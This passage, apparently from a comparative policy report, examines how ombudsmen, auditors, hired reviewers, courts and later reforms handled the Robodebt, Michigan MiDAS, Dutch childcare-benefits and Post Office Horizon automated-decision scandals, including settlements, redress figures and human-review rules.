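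A department can still prevent a ruling by settling the case on terms that suit the recipient. Kyrou acknowledges this, but says the president could warn ministers and ask the Council to investigate when sending the case to the panel. This can work only if someone at the tribunal notices the pattern before the department has settled the cases one by one.

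## Ombudsmen, auditors and commissioned reviewers

A tribunal member who cancelled one debt had no power over the thousands of others. Ombudsmen, auditors and hired reviewers can examine a whole programme, and some of them found serious faults years before the authorities admitted the full harm. Their powers varied a good deal:

| Reviewer | Could demand documents? | Could stop the practice? |
|---|---|---|
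| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Yes, by formal notice | No, could only recommend changes |
| PwC, hired by DHS | No | No |
| Dutch National Ombudsman | Yes | No, could only recommend changes |
| Michigan Auditor General | Yes | No, could only report findings |
| US Department of Labor | Yes, from states it funded | Indirectly, by withholding money |
| Second Sight, Deloitte and Jonathan Swift, hired by the Post Office | No | No |

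### Australia: how DHS tried to shape the Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman handles complaints about federal departments and can open an investigation on his own initiative. His office received 331 complaints about OCI debts between November 2016 and March 2017, according to the Parliament of Australia. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, began investigating in January.

The Ombudsman's staff met officials from DHS and DSS on 16 January. Scott Britton of DHS wrote afterwards that the investigation would focus on how DHS had implemented the OCI, and that the Ombudsman's staff were "comfortable with the policy position". A DSS official's notes of the same meeting give a more qualified account. They record no objection to recovering debts in general, but they do record a question about which legal provisions DHS had used.

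On 30 January the office sent DHS an outline of its report and invited comments, which is a sensible way to catch factual mistakes. In emails published by the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), Michael Robinson of DHS saw the invitation as a "great opportunity to effectively co-write the report". He thought the Ombudsman's staff were so short of time that they would often copy and paste DHS's wording. His colleague Jonathan Hutson wanted to "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness, and objected to words such as "improve" because they implied that something was wrong. The emails are good evidence of what DHS wanted, but not of how much Glenn's staff accepted.

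The Ombudsman's staff kept asking about the law. They noticed that the legal advice from DHS assumed a person would make each decision. On 19 February Louise Macleod, a senior official in the office, asked DSS what authority there was for averaging and requested any legal advice it had received on the subject.

DSS had its 2014 advice, which cast doubt on whether averaging was lawful, and its new advice from January 2017, which allowed averaging as a last resort. Anne Pulford, the DSS lawyer who had written the new advice, told colleagues that Macleod's request covered both. Two disagreed at first but then accepted this, and on the morning of 23 February they had a draft reply that enclosed both. By the afternoon someone had removed the 2014 advice. Serena Wilson, the deputy secretary responsible, approved the shorter reply with the words "fine to go".

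Macleod noticed the gap within a day. DHS had already given her office a 2015 ministerial brief that mentioned DSS's view that the law would have to change, so she asked DSS for that advice too. On 1 March DSS sent both pieces of advice with a misleading explanation. DSS claimed that the 2014 advice had concerned a different proposal, which DHS had since adjusted in response to DSS's concerns, and that DSS had therefore stopped asking for new legislation. In fact the OCI averaged the income of people who did not reply, as it would have under the 2014 proposal.

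In an appendix to a draft report dated 10 March, Macleod and her legal team nevertheless described the averaging correctly and rightly concluded that the legislation did not authorise it. The office removed the appendix before publication, and the NACC found no explanation for the removal.

### What Glenn published

Glenn's report, published on 10 April 2017, dealt mainly with fairness and usability and left open whether averaging was lawful. He said that better planning, testing and risk management could have reduced many of the problems (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system*, 2017).

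Glenn was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". This is a very weak test. The woman in the earlier example earned A$26,000 in half a year and owed nothing, but if DHS had only her annual total, her false debt of A$6,500 would pass because the software had calculated it correctly from that total.

A reader could easily miss that qualification. Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) led with the OCI's poor usability and transparency, but also reported that it was "capable of accurately calculating the debt". DHS accepted all eight of Glenn's recommendations and resumed the programme. Even the NACC's summary, written nine years later, states that Glenn determined that the OCI met legislative requirements.

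The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated again in 2019 and measured the departments against these recommendations, none of which was for DHS to get independent legal advice.

### Did Serena Wilson mislead the Ombudsman?

The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in its 2026 report that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, by leaving out the 2014 advice in February and approving the false explanation in March. She denied intending to mislead.

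Some facts count in Wilson's favour. She is not a lawyer, and two of her officials had independently read Macleod's February request as covering only advice about averaging as a last resort. Other people had drafted the March explanation from old emails. One of them, Catherine Halbert, had told a colleague "it is true" and offered to speak to the Ombudsman's staff. Wilson's lawyers also pointed out that she had asked for legal advice immediately after a January teleconference in which DHS told her it was using averaging, which someone planning a cover-up might not have done.

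The NACC would have been inclined to accept Wilson's denial about the February omission if that had been the only problem, but the March explanation was harder to excuse. Wilson said that DHS had assured her in February 2015 that it would not use averaging, and that she had therefore dropped her objection. By mid-January 2017 she knew that DHS was averaging the income of people who did not respond, and therefore that it had not made the adjustment described in the reply she approved.

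She also had a reason to hide this. In late 2015 Murray Kimber, a DSS manager, asked her whether they should raise concerns with the minister about extending the programme. She said no, because "the Government wants to do it". The NACC inferred that she feared being blamed if the Ombudsman found the OCI unlawful.

The evidence that the March explanation was false is very strong, and the evidence that Wilson knew this is fairly strong. Her motive is inferred from circumstances. The NACC did not refer her or Withnell for prosecution.

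Her conduct does not explain why the published report left out the legal problem. By 10 March Macleod's team had both pieces of advice and had rejected the departments' position. DSS's explanation may have made Glenn's office less confident, but the office could have published its doubts or recommended that DHS get an independent opinion.

### The consultants' report that DHS paid for and never received

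While Glenn was investigating, DHS hired the consulting firm PwC for A$853,859 before tax to review how it handled compliance cases. PwC's proposal included a question about the legal basis for DHS's compliance rules, but according to the NACC, the work did not cover the accuracy of averaged debts or the effect of using averaging more often.

DHS had PwC remove references to "debt" from drafts of the proposal. Shane West, a PwC partner, gave the reasonable explanation that the firm would not be examining debt collection. Jason McNamara, the DHS manager who set most of the scope, told the NACC that he had been buying "arms, legs and brains" rather than a particular document.

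In March McNamara wrote that Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary in charge of Robodebt, wanted to know "how we can increase revenue while minimising outlays". Golightly repeatedly asked for changes to PwC's slides, including a clear statement that using an online system was sound, if that was the firm's view. West asked a colleague whether they were now selling Golightly's message instead of presenting their own analysis. PwC presented to Kathryn Campbell and the minister's chief of staff in April, and to the minister, Alan Tudge, on 22 May.

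By 30 May PwC had a 106-page draft. The consultants thought that the programme's aims were sound, but that its implementation needed a redesign and DHS had to revise its expected savings. The NACC regarded the report as complete, but PwC never delivered it, and neither DHS nor PwC had any written record of why. On 5 June DHS asked PwC for its final invoice, and it paid the second half of the fee, A$469,622.45 including tax.

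DHS avoided having an unwelcome final document in its files, as happened with the Clayton Utz advice a year later. The Royal Commission held Campbell responsible for stopping the report, but the NACC cleared her of corrupt conduct. Delivering the report would probably not have exposed the legal problem, since the consultants had not examined averaging. But it might have made the savings, the main argument for continuing, harder to defend.

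### The Netherlands: criticism of one operation

The Dutch National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, published *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("no power play but fair play") in August 2017, a report on how the tax office treated 232 families who used the Dadim childminding agency in Eindhoven. He concluded that the office had stopped their benefits without proper reasons, asked for documents in unclear terms and taken far too long to handle their objections. He recommended compensation.

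He could not overturn the office's decisions, and he had to leave questions already before an administrative court to the judges. These limits mattered because the Council of State, the highest administrative court, was still upholding all-or-nothing recovery. The ombudsman could say that officials had treated parents unfairly, but he could not give them a partial benefit that the court said they were not entitled to.

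Sandra Palmen had recommended the same thing inside the tax office five months earlier. Even after the Ombudsman recommended it publicly, the office took more than two years to start paying. Because the inquiry was limited, the office could also treat the findings as criticism of one operation rather than of CAF's methods.

### Tens of millions of documents that parliament did not get

A Dutch parliamentary inquiry has much stronger powers than the Ombudsman, since it can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The inquiry that published *Blind voor mens en recht* in February 2024 still missed a store of tens of millions of documents about the benefits affair.

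A tax office employee had known of the store since 2022, when officials were still gathering papers for the inquiry, according to an ANP news agency report in Welingelichte Kringen. Palmen, by then the minister responsible for redress, learned of it in late July 2025. She and Eelco Eerenberg, the junior finance minister, did not tell parliament until April 2026. They later said they regretted the delay, but denied that anyone had meant to withhold information or harm taxpayers.

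That denial could be true. One employee may have known that the files existed without realising that the inquiry needed them, and a large organisation can easily lose track of old data. The denial is a less convincing excuse for the roughly nine months after Palmen found out, because she had given evidence about her own missing memo in 2020 and knew how much a late document could matter. Many of the documents may be duplicates or routine correspondence, so their number is a poor guide to their importance. Someone will have to search them before anyone can tell whether the inquiry's conclusions should change.

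### Michigan: audits and a federal rule

The legislature appoints Michigan's Auditor General, who can inspect state agencies' records and publish findings. The agencies reply to those findings. His office published two relevant audits in 2016. The February audit dealt mainly with the MiDAS computer system, and the April audit mainly with the UIA's service to claimants. The April audit was more useful to the accused because it exposed the unanswered calls and defective notices that had kept people from appealing in time.

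Both audits came after the UIA ended auto-adjudication in August 2015. They could still help people already accused, but auditors normally test whether an agency follows its rules and procedures, and don't reopen individual cases. The UIA had to do that in its own review.

Auditors can also push an agency towards more accusations. Before MiDAS, the Auditor General had criticised the UIA for failing to collect money, as Carr describes. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud* reports that a later audit, covering 2020 to 2022, found the agency had set fraud penalties too low at least 49.4 per cent of the time and might have missed US$840 million. These findings are legitimate if the fraud was real, but an agency criticised mainly for uncollected money has a reason to accuse too many people. Auditors should therefore check for false findings of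 fraud at the same time.

The US Department of Labor had more influence over the UIA because it pays for states to administer unemployment benefits and can withhold the money if they break federal requirements. In October 2015, after the warning from claimants' lawyers, it told all states that a computer match was not enough to establish an overpayment or fraud. An agency had to check the facts independently and give the claimant a chance to respond.

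The UIA had already stopped auto-adjudication by then. It was also facing a lawsuit and bad publicity, so it is hard to say how much federal pressure contributed to the decision. The department's effect on old cases is clearer. Its refusal to accept quarterly averaging led the UIA to reverse thousands of findings without any claimant having to prove that the method was wrong.

### The Post Office: three reviews and one reassuring word

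In 2012, after pressure from members of parliament, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm run by the forensic accountants Ron Warmington and Ian Henderson. They were to look for "systemic" problems with Horizon. They had no legal powers and relied on the Post Office for documents and payment.

In their interim report of July 2013, the reviewers wrote that they had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems with the software. They also described two faults that had affected 76 branches, and criticised investigators for concentrating on recovering money instead of finding out why it was missing. The Post Office emphasised the absence of systemic problems.

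The word "systemic" made the result sound better than it was. Seventy-six branches were less than 1 per cent of the network, but a fault in one branch could be enough to convict an innocent person. A court trying that person needed to know whether Horizon's figures for her branch were correct, and it could not infer that from the system's record at other branches.

The Post Office then set up a mediation scheme, and about 150 subpostmasters applied. Second Sight examined their cases and asked for the Post Office's prosecution files, but did not get full access. In March 2015 the Post Office closed the group overseeing the scheme and ended Second Sight's contract. It said it would offer mediation in all remaining cases that had not been before a court, so the group had no further role. This excluded most of the people with convictions.

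Second Sight finished a more critical report that April. Warmington and Henderson wrote that Horizon could in some circumstances be systemically flawed from a user's point of view, and complained that the Post Office had withheld documents. The Post Office publicly disputed their findings.

The Post Office already had reason to take them seriously. In 2014 the accounting firm Deloitte had reviewed documents about Horizon's controls for the Post Office, without testing the software. The review found that Fujitsu staff could add correcting transactions to a branch's accounts, and that people with enough access to the database could change records and hide the change. The Post Office kept the review confidential and continued to deny publicly that anyone could alter branch accounts remotely.

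Tim Parker, who became the Post Office's chair in 2015, asked the senior barrister Jonathan Swift to examine how the company had handled the complaints. Swift read Deloitte's work and saw that it contradicted what the Post Office had been saying. In February 2016 he recommended investigating remote access further and getting legal advice on whether prosecutors had charged people with theft without enough evidence to get them to admit false accounting.

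Parker did not give Swift's report to the full board. He later told the public inquiry that he had followed legal advice about keeping it confidential. After the subpostmasters began their group action that spring, the Post Office stopped the follow-up work as a separate exercise and left the issues to its litigation lawyers to handle as part of its defence. The public did not see Swift's report until 2022.

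### Would stronger powers have helped?

More power to demand documents would have helped Second Sight most. It would have helped Glenn less, because he could already issue a formal notice and his staff had the 2014 advice before he published. The Dutch parliamentary inquiry had even stronger powers, but it could not ask for a particular store of documents that nobody had mentioned. Reviewers need to compare what they receive with other records, as Macleod did with the ministerial brief, and officials need to be obliged to volunteer relevant material.

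The authorities' influence over what reviewers were asked was at least as damaging. DHS hired PwC to improve a process, but not to check whether the debts were right. The Post Office asked Second Sight about systemic faults when the accused needed to know about individual losses. Narrow reviews are often useful, but when a reviewer reports that a system works, the summary should also list the important questions the review did not answer. Otherwise, the authority can quote the favourable part as a general endorsement.

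Giving an ombudsman the power to halt a programme is harder to justify, because one official, who might be wrong, could then suspend a policy approved by Cabinet over a disputed reading of the law. Under his existing powers, Glenn could have recommended in April 2017 that DHS ask the Solicitor-General whether averaging was lawful. When DHS did ask, the answer took only about a month. DHS accepted every recommendation Glenn did make, and would have found it awkward to refuse this one in public.

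## Lawsuits that ended the programmes

A claimant in a higher court could ask the judge to rule on an authority's whole method, and the authority then had to defend it in public. An ombudsman could recommend a change and a tribunal could cancel one debt, but neither could force such a defence. In court, both sides also had to hand over relevant documents, including ones that damaged their own case, and the authority had to obey the judgment or appeal.

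An authority could still avoid a court ruling by cancelling the claimant's debt, as it could in a tribunal. It could also spend more on the case than the claimant could.

### Robodebt: a debt of A$1.48

In February 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, challenged Robodebt in the Federal Court on behalf of Madeleine Masterton, a nurse. DHS had told her she owed about A$4,000. After she sued, DHS recalculated the debt as zero and argued that there was nothing left to decide. But the government's lawyers had already had to work out how to defend averaging. In March they advised that the government's position was weak. That advice led to the request for the Solicitor-General's opinion that August.

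Victoria Legal Aid sued again in June, this time for Deanna Amato. DHS had demanded about A$2,750 from her over student payments and had seized her tax refund of about A$1,710. Once she sued, DHS obtained her actual earnings figures and cut the debt to A$1.48. The case continued because she also wanted interest on the money DHS had taken.

That November, the government stopped relying on averaging alone. Eight days later, it agreed to orders in which Justice Jennifer Davies declared Amato's debt invalid. The official who raised the debt had no information that could show DHS had overpaid her. The 10 per cent penalty and the seizure of her refund were also invalid, and she received about A$92 in interest.

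The orders settled only Amato's case, but the same reasoning applied to every debt based solely on averaging, and the government had now conceded it in a public court. DHS had avoided such a ruling until then by never appealing against the tribunal's decisions.

The law firm Gordon Legal brought a class action over the money. The government announced refunds in May 2020 and settled the remaining claims that November, on the day the trial was due to start. It paid A$112 million, including legal costs, and did not admit liability. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. Roughly 400,000 people shared the A$112 million, an average of A$280 each before costs.

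Because the case settled before trial, no minister or senior official had to give evidence in it. The material Murphy had seen did not persuade him that they had known the debts were unlawful, and he remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later published the emails and legal advice described earlier. Gordon Legal went back to court and alleged that officials had knowingly misused their powers. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, plus legal and administrative costs, subject to the court's approval. That was more than four times the first settlement, so the evidence that came out after 2021 probably got the claimants much more money.

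### Horizon: 555 people share the cost of one case

Lee Castleton's case had shown how risky it was for a subpostmaster to fight alone. In *Bates v Post Office*, which began in April 2016, about 555 claimants shared one legal team and one computer expert. A commercial litigation funder paid most of the costs in return for a share of any money they won. Mr Justice Fraser first tried the questions that affected all the claimants, starting with the contract and then Horizon.

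Fraser's first judgment, in March 2019, made the Post Office responsible for explaining a shortfall. It had to act in good faith and investigate the cause fairly before it demanded payment. A subpostmaster who had disputed a shortfall did not legally accept it by using the "settle centrally" button. The Post Office responded in the middle of the second trial by asking Fraser to step down for apparent bias. He refused, and the Court of Appeal denied it permission to appeal.

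The second trial depended on the disclosure of Fujitsu's records. The claimants asked for its log of known errors. The Post Office's lawyers first called the log a "red herring" and then said it was not theirs to hand over. The claimants eventually got the log and more than 200,000 internal fault reports, which allowed their expert to trace a particular fault to particular branches. Seema Misra's expert had been unable to do this in 2010.

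Fraser published his second judgment on 16 December 2019. He found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times. He compared the Post Office's denials to insisting that the earth is flat.

The parties had settled five days earlier for £57.75 million. Legal costs and the funder's share took about £46 million, leaving around £11.75 million, or about £21,000 for each claimant. These deductions came to about £83,000 per claimant, more than three times the £25,000 shortfall that Castleton had originally disputed. Even a subpostmaster who was sure to win could not sensibly have brought this case alone.

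The settlement also excluded the claimants from a compensation scheme that the Post Office opened in 2020 for people who had not sued. For a time, some of those who had exposed the faults could therefore expect less compensation than people who had stayed out of the case. The government later set up a separate scheme for the claimants.

### From the civil judgments to the 2024 Act

A civil judgment can't overturn a criminal conviction. But the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, relied on Fraser's findings when it sent dozens of cases back to the courts in 2020. A Crown Court quashed the first six convictions that December.

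In April 2021, in the appeals of Jo Hamilton and others, the Court of Appeal cleared 39 people on two grounds. It held that they had not been able to get a fair trial, and it went further by holding that the Post Office should never have prosecuted them. The second ground mattered to them because it blamed the prosecutor's conduct as well as missing evidence.

Each person still had to appeal, and many wanted nothing more to do with courts or the Post Office. By January 2024 the courts had overturned only about a hundred convictions. That month a television drama about Bates's campaign caused a public outcry, and within days the government promised legislation.

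The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act took effect in May 2024. It automatically quashed convictions for theft, fraud, false accounting and similar offences if the Post Office or public prosecutors had brought the case and the person had worked in a branch that used Horizon. The Act left out cases that the Court of Appeal had already decided, including the three convictions the court upheld in 2021. Scotland passed its own Act.

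Critics objected that Parliament was overruling the courts and would clear some people who really had stolen. The government accepted that risk, and required anyone claiming compensation for a quashed conviction to sign a statement of innocence. The constitutional objection has some force. But individual appeals would have taken years and often still not separated the guilty from the innocent, because the prosecutor had failed to keep or obtain the evidence needed to do so.

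### The Post Office inquiry and the police

Fraser sent papers to the Director of Public Prosecutions because he was concerned about evidence that Fujitsu staff had given in earlier trials. The police opened an investigation in 2020. Post Office Scandal reports that the investigation costs as much as £750,000 a month and that the police are waiting for the public inquiry's final report before they recommend charges. The police have also warned that prosecutions might not begin for another five years unless they get nearly twice as many investigators.

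The inquiry's first volume, on the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation, appeared in July 2025. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) wrote on 8 July 2026 that he was "some months away" from finishing the other five. He must first warn everyone he intends to criticise and consider their replies, and by that date he had sent the warning letters for volumes 2 and 3. He decided to publish all five together because a reader could not properly understand one without the others. That is reasonable for a history of linked decisions, but the police are waiting for the full report, so a delay to any volume also delays possible charges.

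### Michigan: why 40,000 accusations led to 8,100 possible claims

The United Auto Workers union, the Sugar Law Center and several accused claimants sued Michigan in federal court in April 2015. The UIA ended auto-adjudication four months later, though the lawsuit was not the only pressure on it. Hector's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* describes the 2017 settlement, which required the state to ensure that claimants received notice of an accusation and had time to answer it. The state also stopped collecting from people accused during the nearly two years of automatic findings. Some of them had therefore kept losing wages for well over a year after the agency ended auto-adjudication.

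The agency refunded about US$21 million after its own review. A second case, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, was filed in September 2015 and sought compensation for the harm caused by the seizures. The state first argued that the case was filed too late, because Michigan law generally gave people six months to start such a claim against the state. An appeals court held that the six months ran from the notice of the fraud finding, which many claimants had never seen.

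In April 2019 the state Supreme Court ruled that the six-month time limit ran from the seizure of a person's property, which allowed the case to continue but with fewer claimants. They had sued on 9 September 2015, so the court admitted only people from whom the state had first taken money on or after 9 March. Someone who lost a tax refund in February 2015 was excluded, even if the state kept taking her wages all summer. Jason Doss, the car worker, noticed in March 2015 that part of his pay was missing, so his right to compensation could have depended on whether the state first took his money before 9 March.

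In July 2022 the court ruled that the claimants could seek damages for a breach of the state constitution. According to the State of Michigan, the two sides then worked with a mediator, who had detailed records of what the state had seized and what it had already refunded. They settled for US$20 million that October.

The Detroit Free Press's *Court OKs $20M settlement in unemployment false fraud suit* (2023) reports that the lawyers had a list of about 8,100 eligible people, one in five of the roughly 40,000 accused. Some of the rest had lost money too early to qualify, and the state had never collected from others. Eligible people still had to return a registration form and a claim form by two deadlines in April 2023. Carr's figure of roughly 3,000 people in the final settlement of January 2024 suggests that most of the 8,100 did not complete a successful claim. The lawyers already had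 the names, so they could probably have paid more people if the settlement had not required forms.

### The Netherlands: journalists and parliament

Dutch parents sued, but the Council of State sided with the tax office until 2019, so most of the pressure came from outside the courts. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published internal documents, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking about them. Much of the journalists' and politicians' early evidence came from Eva González Pérez's cases.

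The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, four weeks after *Ongekend onrecht* appeared. All-or-nothing recovery had already ended when the cabinet resigned. The resignation affected the ministers fairly little, since an election was due in March and they stayed on as caretakers. Mark Rutte's party won, and he went on to lead the next government.

Redress has been much slower. According to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), 69,000 people applied and the government recognised more than 43,000 as victims. Each gets at least €30,000 (Rijksoverheid, *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen*, 2026) and can claim more for losses such as a home or a job. The government told the upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2026), that the average amount was about €40,400 and that it had paid over €1.7 billion under the two main schemes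 by the end of 2025.

Some of this money may have gone to the wrong people. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) summarises a report in the newspaper NRC, which relied on seven unnamed sources and internal emails and memos. If the figure is right, nearly half of all recognised victims were wrongly compensated. The dispute is largely about whether the tax office had warned parents before it stopped their benefits. Officials assumed for years that it had not, but a register of old letters later suggested that it often had. Even so, a warning letter would not justify reclaiming €9,000 over a €180 gap, so some of these parents may still have suffered from all-or-nothing recovery.

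### The two rulings of 25 November 2026

On 25 November 2026, the Hague District Court held the state liable to the three children of an affected mother. In *Rechter oordeelt*, Van Arendonk (2026) calls this an interim judgment because the court must still decide what harm the children suffered.

The state had already accepted liability to the mother, but argued that this gave her children no claim and that they had received a payment under a scheme for victims' children. According to Blik op Nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the judges agreed that the benefit rules protect only the parent who applies. But they found that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires the government to weigh a child's interests in its decisions, and that the children depended on the family's income. The tax office had reclaimed,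 offset or withheld large sums for eight benefit years, so it could have foreseen that the family would get into serious financial trouble.

The office reclaimed more than €200,000, some of it rightly. From 2017 the state seized part of the mother's wages, which left her with €1,359 a month from a gross salary of about €3,718. She received €197,092 in compensation, and her children received between €6,000 and €8,000 each. These figures come from *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article on the partisan site De Dagelijkse Standaard that cites the judgment.

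The court called the case exceptional, said its ruling did not make the state liable to every victim's child, and urged the two sides to settle. A court in the central Netherlands had rejected a similar claim in June. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton*, the family in that case had received about €690,000, but the court found that the tax office had repeatedly asked the mother for proof and had been entitled to reclaim the money. The government has promised, in answers published by Officiële bekendmakingen, never to reclaim compensation it has paid.

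The Council of State's ruling of the same day concerned the label of "intent or gross negligence". Parents who wrongly had the label can claim a separate payment. The benefits agency refused one woman because it found no sign of the label in its systems, and she objected that she had no way to check. The Council's own summary, Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie bij hersteloperatie* (2026), sets out what the agency must now give the court:

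| What the agency finds in the recovery file | What it must provide |
|---|---|
| It refused a personal repayment plan or debt settlement for some other reason | The documents giving that reason |
| No request for either, but a standard repayment plan | The documents on the standard plan |
| Nothing about any of these | An account of how and where it searched, and a reply to the parent's own evidence |

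The agency does not have to hand over the whole file, and it has ten weeks to make a new decision. The last row matters most because the agency can no longer rely on an empty search result alone as its answer.

A week later the Council acknowledged that a court order can achieve little when an agency can't keep up. Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026) reports that about 16,000 parents were still waiting for a decision on their actual losses. By law, a court can give the agency only two more weeks unless the court can set a realistic deadline, which it could not do because the agency could not say how long its decisions take. The Council also suspended until June 2027 the fines for missing the two-week deadline, because they had not led to faster decisions.

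A lower court had refused to follow this approach in July. Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports that it set a deadline of 66 weeks and a fine of €50 a day, because parents could not enforce a judgment without a fine. The Council conceded that the lower court had a point about legal protection but kept its own approach.

### How long it took, and what the authorities have paid

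| Case | Harm began | Practice ended | Time | Main redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 | November 2019 | More than 4 years | A$751 million in refunds; settlements of A$112 million and A$475 million |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | August 2015 | 22 months | About US$21 million in refunds; settlement of US$20 million |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Mid-2000s | October 2019 | About 14 years | Over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025 |
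| Horizon | 2000 | Post Office prosecutions: 2013; automatic liability for shortfalls: 2019 | 13 and 19 years | About £1.73 billion by September 2026 |

The Horizon figure comes from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. It counts more than 14,000 recipients, so the average payment was at most about £124,000. The 2019 settlement was worth about 3 per cent of the Horizon figure. The scheme for people with quashed convictions closes to new claims in July 2027. From November 2026, people who accepted a fixed sum for their shortfalls and think it was too low can ask for an independent review.

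Once a major lawsuit had begun, change came fairly quickly. Averaging ended nine months after Masterton sued, and Michigan's auto-adjudication ended four months after the federal case began. The Post Office lost the ruling on its contract with subpostmasters just under three years after being sued. Most of the delay came earlier, while the people affected had neither the money to sue nor the documents to show they shared the same problem.

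## Human review after the scandals

After lawsuits and inquiries ended the old practices, governments promised that people would check what computers produced. For that review to be more than nominal, reviewers need information, time, authority, and protection if managers dislike their decisions. Most of the reforms provide only some of these.

### Michigan: staff review accusations, but not every frozen payment

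Michigan was the first to bring reviewers back, and its staff must now review every accusation of unemployment fraud.

This rule did little for people whose payments were frozen early in the pandemic, because the UIA did not regard a freeze as an accusation. Bridge Michigan reports that in the spring of 2020 the state flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims for possible fraud, which froze payments for weeks or months. The agency's director since June 2019 was Steve Gray, the law professor who had helped expose the false findings. He said that stopping a payment did not necessarily mean the agency thought the claimant had committed fraud. A freeze is less serious than a finding of fraud, but it still left people who had just lost their jobs without benefits until they could prove who they were.

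The UIA had good reason to worry about criminals using stolen identities. State police warned that more than 100,000 claims might be false. But even if 100,000 of the claims the agency flagged were false, about four in five flagged claims would have been honest. By 6 July the agency had resolved 445,000 of the flagged claims, but it did not disclose how many were fraudulent.

Staff had too little time. By the end of April, they had resolved only 20 per cent of 37,000 eligibility disputes within three weeks, compared with 74 per cent over the previous five years. Old errors also went uncorrected. Judges had cleared Felicia Christian of fraud in 2018 and 2019, but when she lost her job in 2020, the state took nearly US$300 from her benefits every two weeks toward the disputed debt.

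Reviewers may also need protection from pressure to accuse, since auditors had complained before MiDAS that staff were too hesitant to do so.

In 2021 more than 30 legislators sponsored a bill requiring an independent expert to audit MiDAS's code. It never left committee, according to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023). In 2022 the UIA chose Deloitte to build a replacement for MiDAS. New software could remove traps such as the "I needed the money" answer, which could still lead to an accusation in March 2020, but the agency would also need enough staff to avoid rushing them.

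### The Netherlands: five years without intensive checks

The Dutch benefits agency halted its intensive supervision of claims in 2020 because of the childcare affair, and began restarting it in phases in 2025. Accountancy Vanmorgen (2026) reports this, citing answers to parliament by Eelco Eerenberg, the junior finance minister. The halt protected families from the old checks but left the government knowing less about errors. Eerenberg could not say how much of the roughly €20.7 billion paid in benefits in 2024 had gone to fraud or mistakes. A small random sample would have produced an estimate without singling out any group.

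The proportionate recovery rule that the Council of State adopted in 2019 is probably the most important safeguard for parents who face checks again. Under it, a caseworker who wrongly rejects one receipt should now do much less damage. The agency could show whether the checks have also improved by publishing how often caseworkers now send the reminders they used to neglect.

The government also opened a public register in 2022 where authorities describe the algorithms they use. Parents can learn from it that a model exists, which Dutch parents did not know for years, but it does not give caseworkers the reasons for a particular score or the authority to ignore it.

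Some of the harshness comes from the benefit rules themselves. Eerenberg acknowledged that people whose savings slightly exceed the limit can still lose a benefit entirely. The government plans to pay childcare providers directly, so it should have far fewer large advances to reclaim from parents.

### Britain: a right to human intervention, and scores that only go up

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed British restrictions on important decisions made solely by computer. The campaign group Big Brother Watch warned in *Computer says no* (2025) that such decisions could become more common. The Act still requires safeguards, including a right to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. It also treats a decision as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement, so a department should not be able to avoid the safeguards by having an employee approve every result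 unread, though much depends on how regulators and courts interpret "meaningful". The right to human intervention will mainly help people who know about it and object in time.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The model profiled about a million people in one year, according to Big Brother Watch, which considers it biased. The group also says the DWP went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret. Without figures on how many flagged people had done nothing wrong and how often staff rejected a flag, outsiders can't tell whether human review of these cases is more than nominal.

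In an investigation of local councils, Big Brother Watch found that benefits officers could sometimes raise an applicant's risk score but could not lower one that looked wrong. The score determined how much evidence the applicant had to provide, so an officer who thought a score was too high could not reduce the evidence required.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced a bill that would give people a right to know why an automated system had decided against them. He cited the Post Office scandal, according to Computer Weekly's *Lord introduces bill to regulate public sector AI and automation*. Parliament still listed it as a bill in May 2026.

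### Australia: recommendations accepted but not enacted

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions. Under this framework, agencies would explain their systems in plain language, offer a clear route to review, and let independent experts examine the rules. The Commission also recommended that the government consider creating a body to monitor and audit these systems. The government accepted both recommendations in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). Because the Commission had asked it only to "consider" these changes, the government could accept them without setting a deadline.

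The public consultation on the framework ended in January 2025. By November 2026, the government had still not said when it would publish a draft, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) from the Vietnamese outlet Tin Tức.

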